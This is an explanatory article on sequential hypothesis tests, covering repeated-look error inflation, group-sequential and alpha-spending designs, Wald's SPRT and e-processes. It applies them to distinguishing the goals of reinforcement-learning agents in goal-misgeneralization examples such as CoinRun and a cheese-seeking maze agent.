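# Sequential hypothesis tests and anytime-valid stopping rules for telling apart an agent's goals

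## Candidate goals as predictions about behaviour

Sequential hypothesis testing is the branch of statistics for evidence that arrives one observation at a time. After each observation, the investigator either stops and reaches a verdict or collects more data. Abraham Wald developed the theory in the 1940s for wartime quality control, and it has since spread to clinical trials and online experiments. It is also suited to finding out what goal a trained agent pursues. The investigator can treat each candidate goal as a statistical hypothesis that predicts the agent's choices, observe those choices over many episodes, and reject a goal once its predictions have failed badly enough.

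In reinforcement learning, an algorithm adjusts a policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) so that it earns more of a numerical reward. The designer chooses the reward, but nobody writes a goal into the policy. As a result, a policy that earns the maximum reward in training may turn out to pursue something else when its environment changes.

### Goals that training does not separate

The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a platform video game in which the only reward comes from reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin always sat at the far right, next to a wall, then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged enemies and obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization,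 where an agent keeps its capabilities in a new setting but earns little reward because it appears to optimise a different reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication.

"Get the coin" and "go right" required the same behaviour on every training level, so pursuing either goal earned the same reward. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity and gives a general lemma that training in an environment that is ambiguous between two goals may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one in other environments.

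An investigator cannot infer an agent's goal from the training set alone, even when some training levels distinguish the candidate goals. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built a maze environment, Cheese in the Corner, in which a mouse earns a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese. The rival goal, which is never rewarded, is to reach the top left corner. If the cheese is in that corner, every policy that is optimal for the corner goal is also optimal for the cheese goal, and they call the level non-distinguishing. If the cheese is somewhere else the mouse can reach, some policy that is optimal for the corner goal does badly at collecting cheese, and the level is distinguishing. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten. Under ordinary training, with levels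 drawn from a fixed mixture, agents kept misgeneralizing until the share reached about 10 per cent. Training methods that search for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score worked with a share of 1 per cent. In CoinRun, by contrast, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of levels greatly improved generalization.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues define their terms by what training could teach the agent, so they treat the two goals asymmetrically. A symmetrical definition is more useful for testing. A *distinguishing episode* is a test situation in which two candidate goals predict different behaviour. Moving the cheese out of the corner does not guarantee one. The generator in Cheese in the Corner places walls at random without checking for an open path, so in some levels no mouse could reach the cheese, and failing to reach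 it is not evidence about the mouse's goal. The forum post *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* points out that in other mazes the cheese lies on the way to the corner. An agent with either goal would then start along the same route.

Episodes that distinguish between goals also differ greatly in how much they reveal. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a conventionally trained agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, but a crude policy that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50 per cent. So even a flawless coin-seeker would be only 1/0.555 = 1.8 times as likely to collect a coin as an agent that runs into coins by chance on its way right. The agent revealed far more about its goal after missing a coin, when it stood jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view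 behind it.

A well-designed episode can distinguish between goals much better. Langosco and colleagues wanted to know whether their agent's goal was "move right" or "move to the wall", which predict the same behaviour even when the coin has moved. They made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and walked through every time. If a wall-seeker slipped through by accident half the time, independently on each occasion, the probability of 114 passes in a row would be about 5 in 10^35.

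### From a goal to action probabilities

That last calculation needed an assumption about how often a wall-seeker slips. Every such calculation needs one, because a goal alone doesn't determine how probable each action is. For example, "the agent seeks cheese" is compatible with any record if the agent is clumsy enough. A *goal hypothesis* is testable only together with a *behaviour model*, which is the set of assumptions that turn a goal into probabilities of actions, including how competent the agent is.

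The usual choice is the Boltzmann rule, also known as softmax or multinomial logit:

P(a) = exp(β × v(a)) / Σ exp(β × v(b)), with the sum running over all available actions b.

Here v(a) is the value of action a to an agent with the goal in question, and β is the agent's *rationality*. At β = 0 the agent picks at random, and when β is large it almost always takes the best action. Suppose a cheese-seeking mouse with β = 0.847 is at a fork where the cheese exit has value 1 and the other exit has value 0. Since exp(0.847) = 2.33 and exp(0) = 1, the mouse takes the cheese exit with probability 2.33/(2.33 + 1) = 0.7. At β = 2 the probability would be 0.88.

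Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain two justifications for the formula, which they write with a scale parameter σ, the inverse of β. Econometricians assume that the agent always takes its best option, but that its preferences include random shocks the observer cannot see. If the shocks have an extreme value distribution, which is a bell-like curve, the Boltzmann rule follows exactly. Machine learning researchers instead give the agent a bonus for randomness and arrive at the same probabilities. Rawat and Rust acknowledge that the assumptions about the shocks are restrictive and that their appeal is largely computational.

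Under this rule, the log odds of one action over another equal β times the difference in their values, so an observer can infer only the product. A mild preference in a reliable agent looks the same as a strong preference in an erratic one, which is why unknown competence needs separate treatment. Choices in one environment also don't determine the values uniquely. Rawat and Rust show that whole families of reward functions imply identical choices in a given environment and lead to different choices only if the environment's dynamics change. They cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that observation in two sufficiently different environments can identify rewards up to a constant. An investigator is therefore unlikely to deduce a unique goal from choices in one setting. The more modest task of comparing a short list of stated goals, in episodes designed to distinguish them, is feasible.

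In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find coloured shapes in small mazes, then gave each agent 100 episodes with every pair of objects. They fitted a score for each object using three quarters of the pairs and used the Boltzmann rule to predict the rest. The rule picked the more frequently chosen object in 89.73 per cent of held-out pairs. This is encouraging, but it tests only the direction of a preference. A model that assigned a probability of 0.9 to choices an agent makes 60 per cent of the time would pass this test, yet multiplying its probabilities together would give badly misleading results.

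A harder case is a maze agent that Langosco and colleagues trained with the cheese always near the top right corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined it at about 5,000 *decision squares*, where one direction leads to the cheese and another to the corner. The agent went to the cheese in 71.4 per cent of the mazes, but its choices varied systematically with distance rather than randomly around a fixed rate. Three measures of distance predicted them with 82.4 per cent accuracy, against 71.4 per cent for always guessing cheese.

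The Boltzmann rule implies some dependence on distance when rewards lose value with delay. With a discount of 5 per cent a step, cheese 20 steps away is worth 0.95^19 = 0.38, and the mouse with β = 0.847 takes the exit towards the cheese with probability 0.58 rather than 0.7. But Mini and colleagues found that straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they controlled for the number of steps, and no calculation of value along the mouse's path would produce that. They conclude that the network pursues several goals depending on context. A behaviour model with one fixed probability per goal is therefore wrong for this agent.

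### A fork with two exits

A simple version of this maze is enough to compare the statistical rules. An agent has trained in mazes where the cheese always lay in the corner. The investigator places it at a fork where one exit leads to the cheese and the other to the corner. A cheese-seeker takes the cheese exit with probability 0.7, and a corner-seeker takes it with probability 0.3. These probabilities follow from the Boltzmann rule with β = 0.847 and a value of 1 for the exit that serves the goal. According to the forum post *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a maze has at most one decision square, so each episode yields one choice. Episodes are independent unless stated otherwise. In practice, this requires a new maze for each episode and an agent that carries nothing over between episodes, since ten runs of a deterministic policy through the same maze amount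 to a single observation.

The *null hypothesis* is the hypothesis the investigator tries to reject, here that the agent seeks the corner, and the *alternative* is that it seeks cheese. The example is symmetrical, so every figure below also holds with the two goals exchanged. Suppose the investigator runs ten episodes and rejects the corner goal if the agent takes the cheese exit six times or more. A *false rejection* means rejecting a goal that is true. A corner-seeker takes the cheese exit at least six times in ten with probability 0.047, which is within the customary limit, written alpha, of 0.05. A *missed rejection* means failing to reject a goal that is false. A cheese-seeker takes the cheese exit five times or fewer with probability 0.150. Which error is worse depends on how the investigator will use the result. If the investigator plans to release the agent as a cheese-seeker, a false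 rejection of the corner goal releases the wrong agent, while a missed rejection only delays the release.

The *p-value* is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of getting data at least as unfavourable to that hypothesis as the observed data. If an agent chooses the cheese seven times out of ten, the p-value is the probability that a corner-seeker would choose it seven or more times out of ten, which is 0.011.

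The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the observed behaviour under one goal hypothesis divided by its probability under another. One cheese choice has probability 0.7 under the cheese goal and 0.3 under the corner goal, so it multiplies the ratio in favour of cheese by 7/3. One corner choice multiplies it by 3/7. The two cancel, and after c cheese choices and k corner choices the ratio is (7/3)^(c − k). Only the lead of one count over the other matters:

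| Lead of cheese choices over corner choices | Likelihood ratio for cheese |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.33 |
| 2 | 5.44 |
| 3 | 12.7 |
| 4 | 29.6 |
| 5 | 69.2 |
| 6 | 161 |

The likelihood ratio compares two goals with each other but doesn't measure whether either one fits the data. Four cheese choices in a row give a ratio of 29.6, and so do 53 cheese choices and 49 corner choices. But in 102 episodes a cheese-seeker would make about 71 cheese choices and a corner-seeker about 31, with a standard deviation of 4.6 in either case, so neither goal explains the 53.

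The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures how fast evidence accumulates. It is the average log likelihood ratio per observation when the first of the two distributions is true. For a cheese-seeker at the fork, it is 0.7 × ln(7/3) + 0.3 × ln(3/7) = 0.339 nats per episode, where a nat is the unit of information under natural logarithms. Ten episodes give 3.39 nats on average, which corresponds to a lead of four. A weaker fork, with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, would give 0.020 nats per episode, so the same evidence would take about seventeen times as many episodes. If an episode does not distinguish the goals, the divergence is zero and repeating the episode adds no evidence.

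A *stopping time* is a rule for when to stop that uses only the data seen so far. "Stop as soon as either exit leads by three" is an example. With a cheese-seeker, it stops at the third episode with probability 0.7³ + 0.3³ = 0.37. "Stop when the cheese lead is at its highest" is not a stopping time, because identifying the highest lead requires data from later episodes.

The same lead can give different p-values even when the likelihood ratio is the same. Two cheese choices in two episodes and six in ten both leave cheese ahead by two, with a likelihood ratio of 5.44. The p-values are 0.09 and 0.047, so only the second is below the 0.05 limit. They differ because a p-value depends on how many episodes the investigator planned, and an investigator who watches until the lead looks convincing hasn't planned a number. How large a lead justifies rejecting a goal, and may the investigator decide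 when to stop after looking at the results?

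## Why repeated looks at the data inflate false rejections

If an investigator calculates a p-value after every episode and rejects a hypothesis about the agent's goal as soon as the p-value falls to 0.05, the risk of a false rejection is well above 5 per cent. The 5 per cent limit applies to a single test, run after a number of episodes fixed in advance. Each further test adds another chance of rejecting a true hypothesis, and because the investigator stops at the first rejection, later episodes cannot reverse it.

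Suppose the agent at the fork really is a corner-seeker, so it takes the cheese exit with probability 0.3, and the investigator tests the corner goal after each episode. Nothing can happen in the first two episodes, because even two cheese choices out of two have a p-value of 0.09. Three out of three have a p-value of 0.027, and a corner-seeker opens that way with the same probability. If it doesn't, four out of five will also reject the corner goal, then five out of seven, and so on. Adding up the probabilities of a first rejection at each episode gives the total risk:

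| Episodes so far | Cheese choices needed to reject the corner goal | Probability of a false rejection by then |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.7% |
| 5 | 4 | 4.4% |
| 7 | 5 | 5.5% |
| 10 | 6 | 7.7% |
| 15 | 9 | 9.0% |
| 20 | 10 | 11.2% |

A single test after ten episodes has an error rate of 4.7 per cent, so testing after each of the ten adds three percentage points. Later on, the test can also reject the corner goal when the data don't favour the cheese goal. After 20 episodes, ten cheese choices are enough to reject the corner goal, although the agent has chosen each exit equally often and the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. After 50 episodes, 21 cheese choices are enough, although the data are then about 880 times as likely under the corner goal as under the cheese goal. The p-value measures only how badly the corner goal predicts the data, not whether the cheese goal predicts them worse.

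### How fast the error grows

In 1969 the statisticians Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated the error rate of a 5 per cent test repeated after every observation. Their tests were two-sided, meaning that a surprising result in either direction counts as a rejection. Ludbrook (2003), in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*, reprints their figures for 10 to 100 tests, and the textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* gives those for 5 and 1,000:

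| Number of tests | Error rate, normally distributed data | Error rate, tosses of a fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14.2% | 0% |
| 10 | 19.4% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 24.8% | 10.7% |
| 50 | 32.0% | 17.1% |
| 100 | 37.4% | 22.7% |
| 1,000 | 53.0% | – |

The error rate for five tosses is zero because even five heads in a row have a two-sided p-value of 0.063, so the coin cannot fail the test before the sixth toss. The number of heads changes in whole steps, so the p-value often jumps past the 5 per cent line without landing near it, which keeps the coin's error rate lower throughout. Choices at a fork behave the same way. Simulations agree with both columns. Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) repeated the coin calculation with 10,000 simulated runs for each entry and found error rates of 22.7 per cent after 100 tosses and 26.4 per cent after 150. Patra and Jha's *Claims, Designs,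 and Guarantees* (2026) simulated studies comparing two groups and found false positives in 37.6 per cent of those with 100 looks.

Ten independent tests would produce at least one false rejection with probability 1 − 0.95^10 = 40 per cent. For ten repeated looks at normal data, the figure is about half that, because each test reuses all the earlier data. The correlation between the standardised results after m and n episodes is √(m/n), which is 0.95 for episodes 9 and 10 but only 0.1 for episodes 10 and 1,000. A test on a record a hundred times as long is therefore close to a new experiment with its own chance of a false rejection, and an investigator who never has to stop can keep extending the record to get more such chances.

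The *law of the iterated logarithm* makes this exact. Let Z be the number of cheese choices minus the number expected from a corner-seeker, divided by its standard deviation. After n episodes with c cheese choices:

Z = (c − 0.3n) / √(0.21n)

In a long record, the test rejects the corner goal when Z reaches about 1.645. If the agent is a corner-seeker, the law of the iterated logarithm implies that Z will rise above (1 − δ) × √(2 ln ln n) infinitely often for any positive δ, however small, but above (1 + δ) × √(2 ln ln n) only finitely often. Since √(2 ln ln n) grows without limit, Z must eventually pass 1.645, or any other fixed value. If the test continues indefinitely, the probability of a false rejection is therefore 1. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) gives the traditional name for this, "sampling to a foregone conclusion". A stricter fixed threshold only delays the false rejection.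 *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (2024) shows that tests with no planned end cannot maintain a constant requirement for significance.

How much this matters in practice depends on the threshold. *Testing Hypotheses in Particle Physics* (2014) quotes the statistician I. J. Good, who considered the objection theoretical because the iterated logarithm "increases with fabulous slowness". He was thinking of a threshold of three standard deviations, and √(2 ln ln n) does not reach 3 until n is about 10^39. But it reaches 1.96, the threshold for a two-sided 5 per cent test, at n = 922, and by the 1969 figures a false rejection is already more likely than not after 1,000 looks. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), which deals with online experiments, also concludes from simulations that the problem is substantial at realistic sample sizes. A simulated maze agent can easily run through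 1,000 episodes, so an investigator could well make this mistake.

These results concern p-values. Many Bayesians hold that their own measures of evidence need no correction for optional stopping.

### A p-value after every action

*Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2015) presents a test of whether an agent follows a hypothesised behaviour, which produces a new p-value at every time step. A behaviour can be any rule that turns the history so far into probabilities for the next action, so a hypothesis about an agent's goal qualifies if it comes with a model of how the agent would act. The test needs no rival hypothesis, so it can show that every candidate is wrong, which a likelihood ratio cannot do. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) includes the test in a larger method for an agent that keeps a list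 of guesses about how other agents behave and needs to check whether those guesses are accurate.

The test starts with *score functions*, which measure how well a sequence of actions agrees with the hypothesis. One of them divides the predicted probability of the action taken by that of the most likely action, then averages over time. If the hypothesis is the corner goal, with probability 0.7 for the corner and 0.3 for the cheese, a corner choice scores 0.7/0.7 = 1 and a cheese choice scores 0.3/0.7 = 0.43. A corner-seeker averages 0.83 and a cheese-seeker 0.60. Another score uses the difference between the probability of the action taken and the probabilities of actions typical under the hypothesis. A third compares how often the agent took each action with its predicted frequency.

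To interpret a score, the investigator needs to know what scores to expect from an agent that follows the hypothesis, so the algorithm simulates some. At each time step it draws an action from the hypothesised probabilities and adds it to a reference sequence. The test statistic is the score of the observed actions minus the score of the reference actions, averaged over all time steps so far and over the chosen score functions. The algorithm also simulates N further sequences, usually 50, and compares each with the reference sequence in the same way. This gives N example values of the statistic when the hypothesis is true.

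The algorithm then fits a *skew-normal distribution* to these examples, which is a normal distribution with an extra parameter that lets it lean to one side. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy argue that the statistic becomes normally distributed in the long run, but early on it can be heavily skewed, and a plain normal curve would fit badly. The algorithm refits the curve less often as data accumulate.

In their final step, they calculate the p-value as the height of the fitted curve at the observed statistic divided by its height at the peak, rather than as the usual probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. They do so because the skew-normal distribution has no simple formula for tail probabilities and because "extreme" is ambiguous when a curve is lopsided. If the fitted curve is normal, its height falls to 1 per cent of the peak at 3.03 standard deviations, where the probability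 of a result at least that far out in either direction is 0.24 per cent. A threshold of 0.01 is then about four times as strict at each step as it appears. With enough steps, however, even a strict fixed threshold inflates false rejections.

In the main experiment, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy simulated 1,000 interactions of 10,000 time steps each and rejected the hypothesis whenever the p-value was below 0.01. The hypothesis was correct in half of the interactions. The agents had 2, 10 or 20 available actions, drew their action probabilities at random and ignored each other. Accuracy was often close to 100 per cent. The main exception was the score based on overall action frequencies, which by itself almost never detected a wrong hypothesis. Over a long interaction, all these agents take every action about equally often, so their frequencies look alike.

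The test did worse with agents that respond to what others do. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy used 78 simple two-player games and three types of adaptive agent, including decision trees and neural networks. The test still generally accepted correct hypotheses, but it had mixed success in rejecting wrong ones, whichever scores it used. This is because the test relies only on observed actions. A decision tree may prescribe one response if its opponent cooperates and another if the opponent doesn't, but if the opponent always cooperates, the second response is never observed. Detection of wrong hypotheses improved greatly when the observing agent acted at random, because this explored more of the tree. Detection remained fairly low for neural networks, some of which had almost identical action probabilities despite being formally different.

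A maze investigator faces the same difficulty, since a test can't reject a wrong goal without episodes that distinguish it from the right one. Even those episodes may not be enough if the predictions are too crude. When the predicted probabilities are the same in every episode, as at the fork, all three scores depend only on the running count of cheese choices. They would not reveal that an agent chooses each exit based on distance if it still takes the cheese exit at the predicted rate overall.

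#### What the accuracy figures measure

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy define accuracy as the percentage of time steps at which the test gives the right answer, which is different from the probability that it ever rejects a true hypothesis. Suppose the test is 99 per cent accurate on 500 true hypotheses, each tested over an interaction of 10,000 steps. It may have rejected five of them at every step and the other 495 never, or it may have rejected all 500 for 100 steps each. An investigator who stops at the first rejection would wrongly discard 1 per cent of the true hypotheses in the first case and all of them in the second.

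The definition suits Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's purpose because their agent continues to interact and can return to a hypothesis when the p-value recovers. They suggest giving up a hypothesis only if the test rejects it persistently. An investigator who stops at the first rejection never sees whether the p-value would recover. For example, if a corner-seeker happens to choose the cheese in its first three episodes, an investigator who stops there records a false rejection. Over 50 episodes, the same agent would average 3 + 0.3 × 47 ≈ 17 cheese choices, well short of the 21 needed to reject the corner goal, and the p-value would usually have recovered.

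### Planning the looks in advance

Clinical trials have the same problem in a more serious form. Doctors must check the results during a trial, because it would be wrong to keep giving patients the worse treatment. The standard solution is a *group-sequential design*, which fixes the number of looks in advance and makes each test strict enough that the total probability of a false rejection is still alpha. With two looks and thresholds c1 and c2 for the standardised results Z1 and Z2, the requirement for a one-sided test is:

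P(Z1 ≥ c1) + P(Z1 < c1 and Z2 ≥ c2) = alpha

Many pairs of thresholds satisfy this equation. Pocock proposed the same threshold at every look. O'Brien and Fleming proposed thresholds that start very high and come down. DeMets and Lan (1994), in *Interim Analysis*, give the constants for five equally spaced looks and a two-sided alpha of 0.05, from which the thresholds follow:

| Look | Pocock: threshold for Z | Equivalent p-value | O'Brien–Fleming: threshold for Z | Equivalent p-value |
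|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 | 0.016 | 4.56 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 2.41 | 0.016 | 3.23 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 0.016 | 2.63 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 2.41 | 0.016 | 2.28 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 2.41 | 0.016 | 2.04 | 0.041 |

Pocock's design stops sooner when the effect is large, but it makes the final test much stricter, so it needs a larger maximum sample. The O'Brien–Fleming design rarely stops at the first look, but its final test is almost the same as an ordinary one. More looks require stricter thresholds. For ten looks, McPherson calculated in 1974 that a p-value threshold of 0.0107 at each look would keep the overall chance of a false rejection at 5 per cent, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis*.

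Looks at the data don't always follow the planned schedule. The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, which compared the drug propranolol with a placebo in 3,837 patients, planned seven looks with O'Brien–Fleming thresholds. At the sixth, Z was 2.82, above the threshold of 2.23, and the trial ended almost a year early. But its monitoring board had met on calendar dates, so the amount of new data between looks varied. Critics also wondered what would have happened if the board had called an extra meeting. DeMets and Lan say that this experience led them to develop *alpha spending*.

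In this method, the investigator chooses a function that says how much of alpha the test may use by the time a fraction t of the planned data has arrived. The function starts at 0 and reaches alpha at t = 1. At each look, the investigator sets the threshold so that the total probability of a false rejection so far stays within the function's value. A function that imitates the O'Brien–Fleming thresholds, for alpha = 0.05, is:

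alpha(t) = 2 − 2Φ(1.96/√t)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Suppose the investigator plans 20 episodes at the fork, with looks after 10 and 20. At the first look, the function allows a false-rejection probability of 0.0056. A corner-seeker makes seven or more cheese choices in ten episodes with probability 0.0106, which exceeds this limit, and eight or more with probability 0.0016, so the threshold is eight. This leaves 0.0484 for the final look. Rejecting at ten or more cheese choices out of 20 adds 0.0466, while rejecting at nine or more would exceed the limit.

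| Look | Alpha available by then | Reject the corner goal at | Total probability of a false rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 10 episodes | 0.0056 | 8 or more cheese choices | 0.0016 |
| After 20 episodes | 0.0500 | 10 or more cheese choices | 0.0482 |

Two uncorrected 5 per cent tests at the same points would together reject a true corner goal 7.6 per cent of the time. The corrected design rejects a true corner goal 4.8 per cent of the time and fails to reject a false one 1.7 per cent of the time. A single test after 20 episodes has the same error rates to one decimal place. But with a cheese-seeker, the corrected design stops after ten episodes 38 per cent of the time, so it needs 16.2 episodes on average instead of 20.

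The investigator can also change when the looks happen, which changes the p-value thresholds. *Sequential Analysis* gives the example of a study with 198 planned observations and three looks, where a function that approximates Pocock's thresholds gave 0.0226, 0.0217 and 0.0217. When the first look came after 76 observations instead of 66, the thresholds became 0.0253, 0.0204 and 0.0216.

This flexibility does not extend to letting the results decide when to look. DeMets and Lan report that, with the usual functions, looking more than twice as often after a promising trend has little effect on the error rate. In the worst case, though, someone who tries hard enough to exploit the method can double the error rate.

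A more basic limit is that the fraction t can't be calculated without a planned total. Suppose the agent makes eight cheese choices in its first ten episodes. If 20 episodes were planned, the investigator rejects the corner goal. If 40 were planned, t is only 0.25, the function allows an alpha of only 0.00009, and rejection would take ten cheese choices out of ten. An investigator who reaches the planned end without a rejection has no alpha left for further episodes, however suggestive the record is. Someone who doesn't know how reliably the agent pursues its goal also has little basis for choosing the total. An e-process needs neither a total nor a schedule. In Patra and Jha's simulation with 100 looks, one such procedure gave false positives in 2.2 per cent of studies.

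## Wald's sequential probability ratio test for two goals

Wald's sequential probability ratio test lets an investigator look after every episode without planning a total. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, set out the theory. The investigator keeps a running likelihood ratio in favour of cheese, which starts at 1, and multiplies it by a new factor after each episode (at the fork, 7/3 for a cheese choice and 3/7 for a corner choice). The test has an upper boundary A, greater than 1, and a lower boundary B, less than 1:

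- If the ratio is A or more, stop and reject the corner goal.
- If the ratio is B or less, stop and reject the cheese goal.
- Otherwise, run another episode.

Checking the results repeatedly raises the risk of a false rejection much less with a fixed boundary for the likelihood ratio than with one for the p-value. After 20 episodes, the p-value can reach 0.05 without cheese being ahead. The likelihood ratio test requires the same lead for cheese at episode 20 as at episode 4, but if the agent seeks the corner, that lead falls by 0.4 per episode on average, to about −8 after 20 episodes. Each further episode therefore adds less to the risk of a false rejection, and the total risk stays small however long the test runs.

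### Where to put the boundaries

Wald derived the boundaries from the error rates the investigator will accept. As before, α limits false rejections, and β limits missed rejections. α′ and β′ denote the test's actual error probabilities.

Consider every sequence of choices that ends at the upper boundary. Each one is at least A times as probable for a cheese-seeker as for a corner-seeker, because that is what reaching the boundary means. Adding up all these sequences shows that a cheese-seeker is at least A times as likely as a corner-seeker to end there. A corner-seeker does so with probability α′. A cheese-seeker does so with probability 1 − β′, since the test is certain to stop eventually and the only other place to stop is the lower boundary. The same argument works at the lower boundary, so:

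1 − β′ ≥ A × α′ and β′ ≤ B × (1 − α′)

If the ratio always landed exactly on a boundary, both would be equalities. Putting in the permitted error rates and solving gives Wald's boundaries:

A = (1 − beta)/alpha and B = beta/(1 − alpha)

With both error rates set at 5 per cent, A is 0.95/0.05 = 19 and B is 1/19. A lead of three gives a likelihood ratio of 12.7, which is below A, and a lead of four gives 29.6. The test at the fork therefore stops as soon as either exit leads by four.

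These boundaries do not quite guarantee the error rates used to set them. The inequalities imply only that α′ is at most alpha/(1 − beta), that β′ is at most beta/(1 − alpha), and that the two actual error rates add up to no more than alpha + beta. If alpha and beta are both 5 per cent, one of the actual rates could in principle be as high as 5.26 per cent, but not both. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, note that popular software uses these boundaries anyway. An investigator who needs to guarantee that each error rate stays within its own limit can set A = 1/alpha and B = beta. At the fork, a ratio of 20 also requires a lead of four, so the stopping rule stays the same.

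### The fork as a gambler's ruin problem

Finding the exact error rate at the fork is equivalent to solving the gambler's ruin problem. Two gamblers start with four coins each and bet one coin per round until one of them has all eight. The lead of cheese choices over corner choices corresponds to the first gambler's net winnings, and the error rate is the probability that the gambler less likely to win each round wins all the coins.

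Let h(d) be the probability that a corner-seeker's record reaches a lead of +4 before −4, given a current lead of d. The next choice raises the lead with probability 0.3 and lowers it with probability 0.7, so:

h(d) = 0.3 × h(d + 1) + 0.7 × h(d − 1)

Rearranging this shows that each increase in h, from one lead to the next, is 7/3 times the increase before it. There are eight increases between h(−4) = 0 and h(4) = 1, and h(0) is the sum of the first four. With r = 7/3:

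h(0) = (r⁴ − 1)/(r⁸ − 1) = 1/(r⁴ + 1) = 1/30.6 = 0.033

The test rejects the corner goal when it is true 3.3 per cent of the time and, by symmetry, accepts it when it is false equally often. The same calculation shows that, for any agent that takes the cheese exit with probability p, the record reaches a lead of +d before −d with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d).

*Wald's identity* gives the average length of the test. If independent quantities share the same finite mean, their expected total at a stopping time equals that mean times the expected number of quantities, provided the expected number is finite. This holds because whether episode n takes place depends only on episodes 1 to n − 1. The agent's choice in episode n is independent of those episodes, so every episode that takes place contributes the same amount on average.

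A cheese-seeker adds 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 to the lead per episode on average. The final lead is +4 with probability 0.967 and −4 with probability 0.033, so its average is 3.74. The expected length of the test is therefore 3.74/0.4 = 9.35 episodes.

An investigator who fixes the number of episodes in advance and decides by majority needs 19 episodes for the same error rate. Wald's test needs half as many on average. When the agent is a cheese-seeker, the test stops after four episodes in 25 per cent of runs and within eight in 61 per cent, but it needs 20 or more in 7 per cent.

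### Overshoot

Wald's identity also gives an approximate length for problems that are harder to solve exactly. The quantity to add up is the log likelihood ratio, whose mean per episode is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the test stops exactly on a boundary and the error rates are exactly alpha and beta, the expected number of episodes for a cheese-seeker is:

((1 − beta) × ln A + beta × ln B) / divergence

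At the fork this is (0.95 × 2.94 − 0.05 × 2.94)/0.339 = 7.8 episodes, about one and a half fewer than the true average. The difference comes from *overshoot*, the amount by which the ratio jumps past the boundary. A ratio of 19 corresponds to a lead of 3.47, but the lead moves in whole steps, so it has to reach four. The test therefore collects more evidence than the boundary requires, so it takes longer than 7.8 episodes on average and has an error rate below 5 per cent.

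Overshoot matters less when each episode provides less evidence. At the weaker fork, where the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, a ratio of 19 corresponds to a lead of 14.7, so the test stops at a lead of 15. Its true error rate is 4.7 per cent. It takes 136 episodes on average, close to the 132 given by Wald's approximation.

Whole steps also limit the available error rates. Novikov, Novikov and Farkhshatov (2021), in *A computational approach to the Kiefer-Weiss problem*, point out that when the two hypotheses are symmetrical, as at the fork, tests with equal error rates can achieve only certain values of that rate. A lead of three gives 7.3 per cent and a lead of four gives 3.3 per cent, so no whole-number lead gives exactly 5. An investigator who wants 5 per cent could choose the lead at random before the first episode, using three with probability 0.43 and four otherwise. The average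 length would drop to 8.1 episodes.

Fischer and Ramdas found a way to use the evidence that overshoot wastes. Their simplest version has no lower boundary, so it can reject the corner goal but never accept it. It rejects when the ratio reaches 1/alpha = 20. Without a lower boundary, Wald's test is an e-process, as Brannath and Fischer (2026) explain in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*. This version's guarantee depends on the ratio's multiplier having an expected value of at most 1 for a corner-seeker. At the fork, the expected value is exactly 1 (0.3 × 7/3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.7 + 0.3 = 1).

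Suppose cheese leads by three, so the ratio is 12.7. Another cheese choice would take it to 29.6, but 20 is enough to reject, so the investigator can count it as 20 without changing any verdict. The multiplier for a cheese choice is then 20/12.7 = 1.57, and the expected multiplier falls to 0.3 × 1.57 + 0.3 = 0.77. The method therefore raises the multipliers by a *boosting factor* before it applies the cap. A factor of 1.76 brings the expected multiplier back to 1, because 0.3 × 1.57 + 0.3 × 1.76 = 1.

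If the agent takes the corner exit, the ratio falls to 12.7 × 3/7 × 1.76 = 9.6 instead of 5.4. One more cheese choice then raises it above 20, and the investigator rejects the corner goal at a lead of three. The ordinary test would need a lead of four. If both tests could run forever, the ordinary one would reject a true corner goal with probability (3/7)^4 = 3.4 per cent, and the boosted one with probability exactly 5 per cent.

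The boosted test never stops later than the test it modifies. In simulations with normal data and alpha = 0.05, Fischer and Ramdas found that it needed 3.4 to 11.8 per cent fewer observations, with the largest reductions when each observation was most informative. The reduction was small in an example based on election audits, where each ballot shifts the ratio only slightly.

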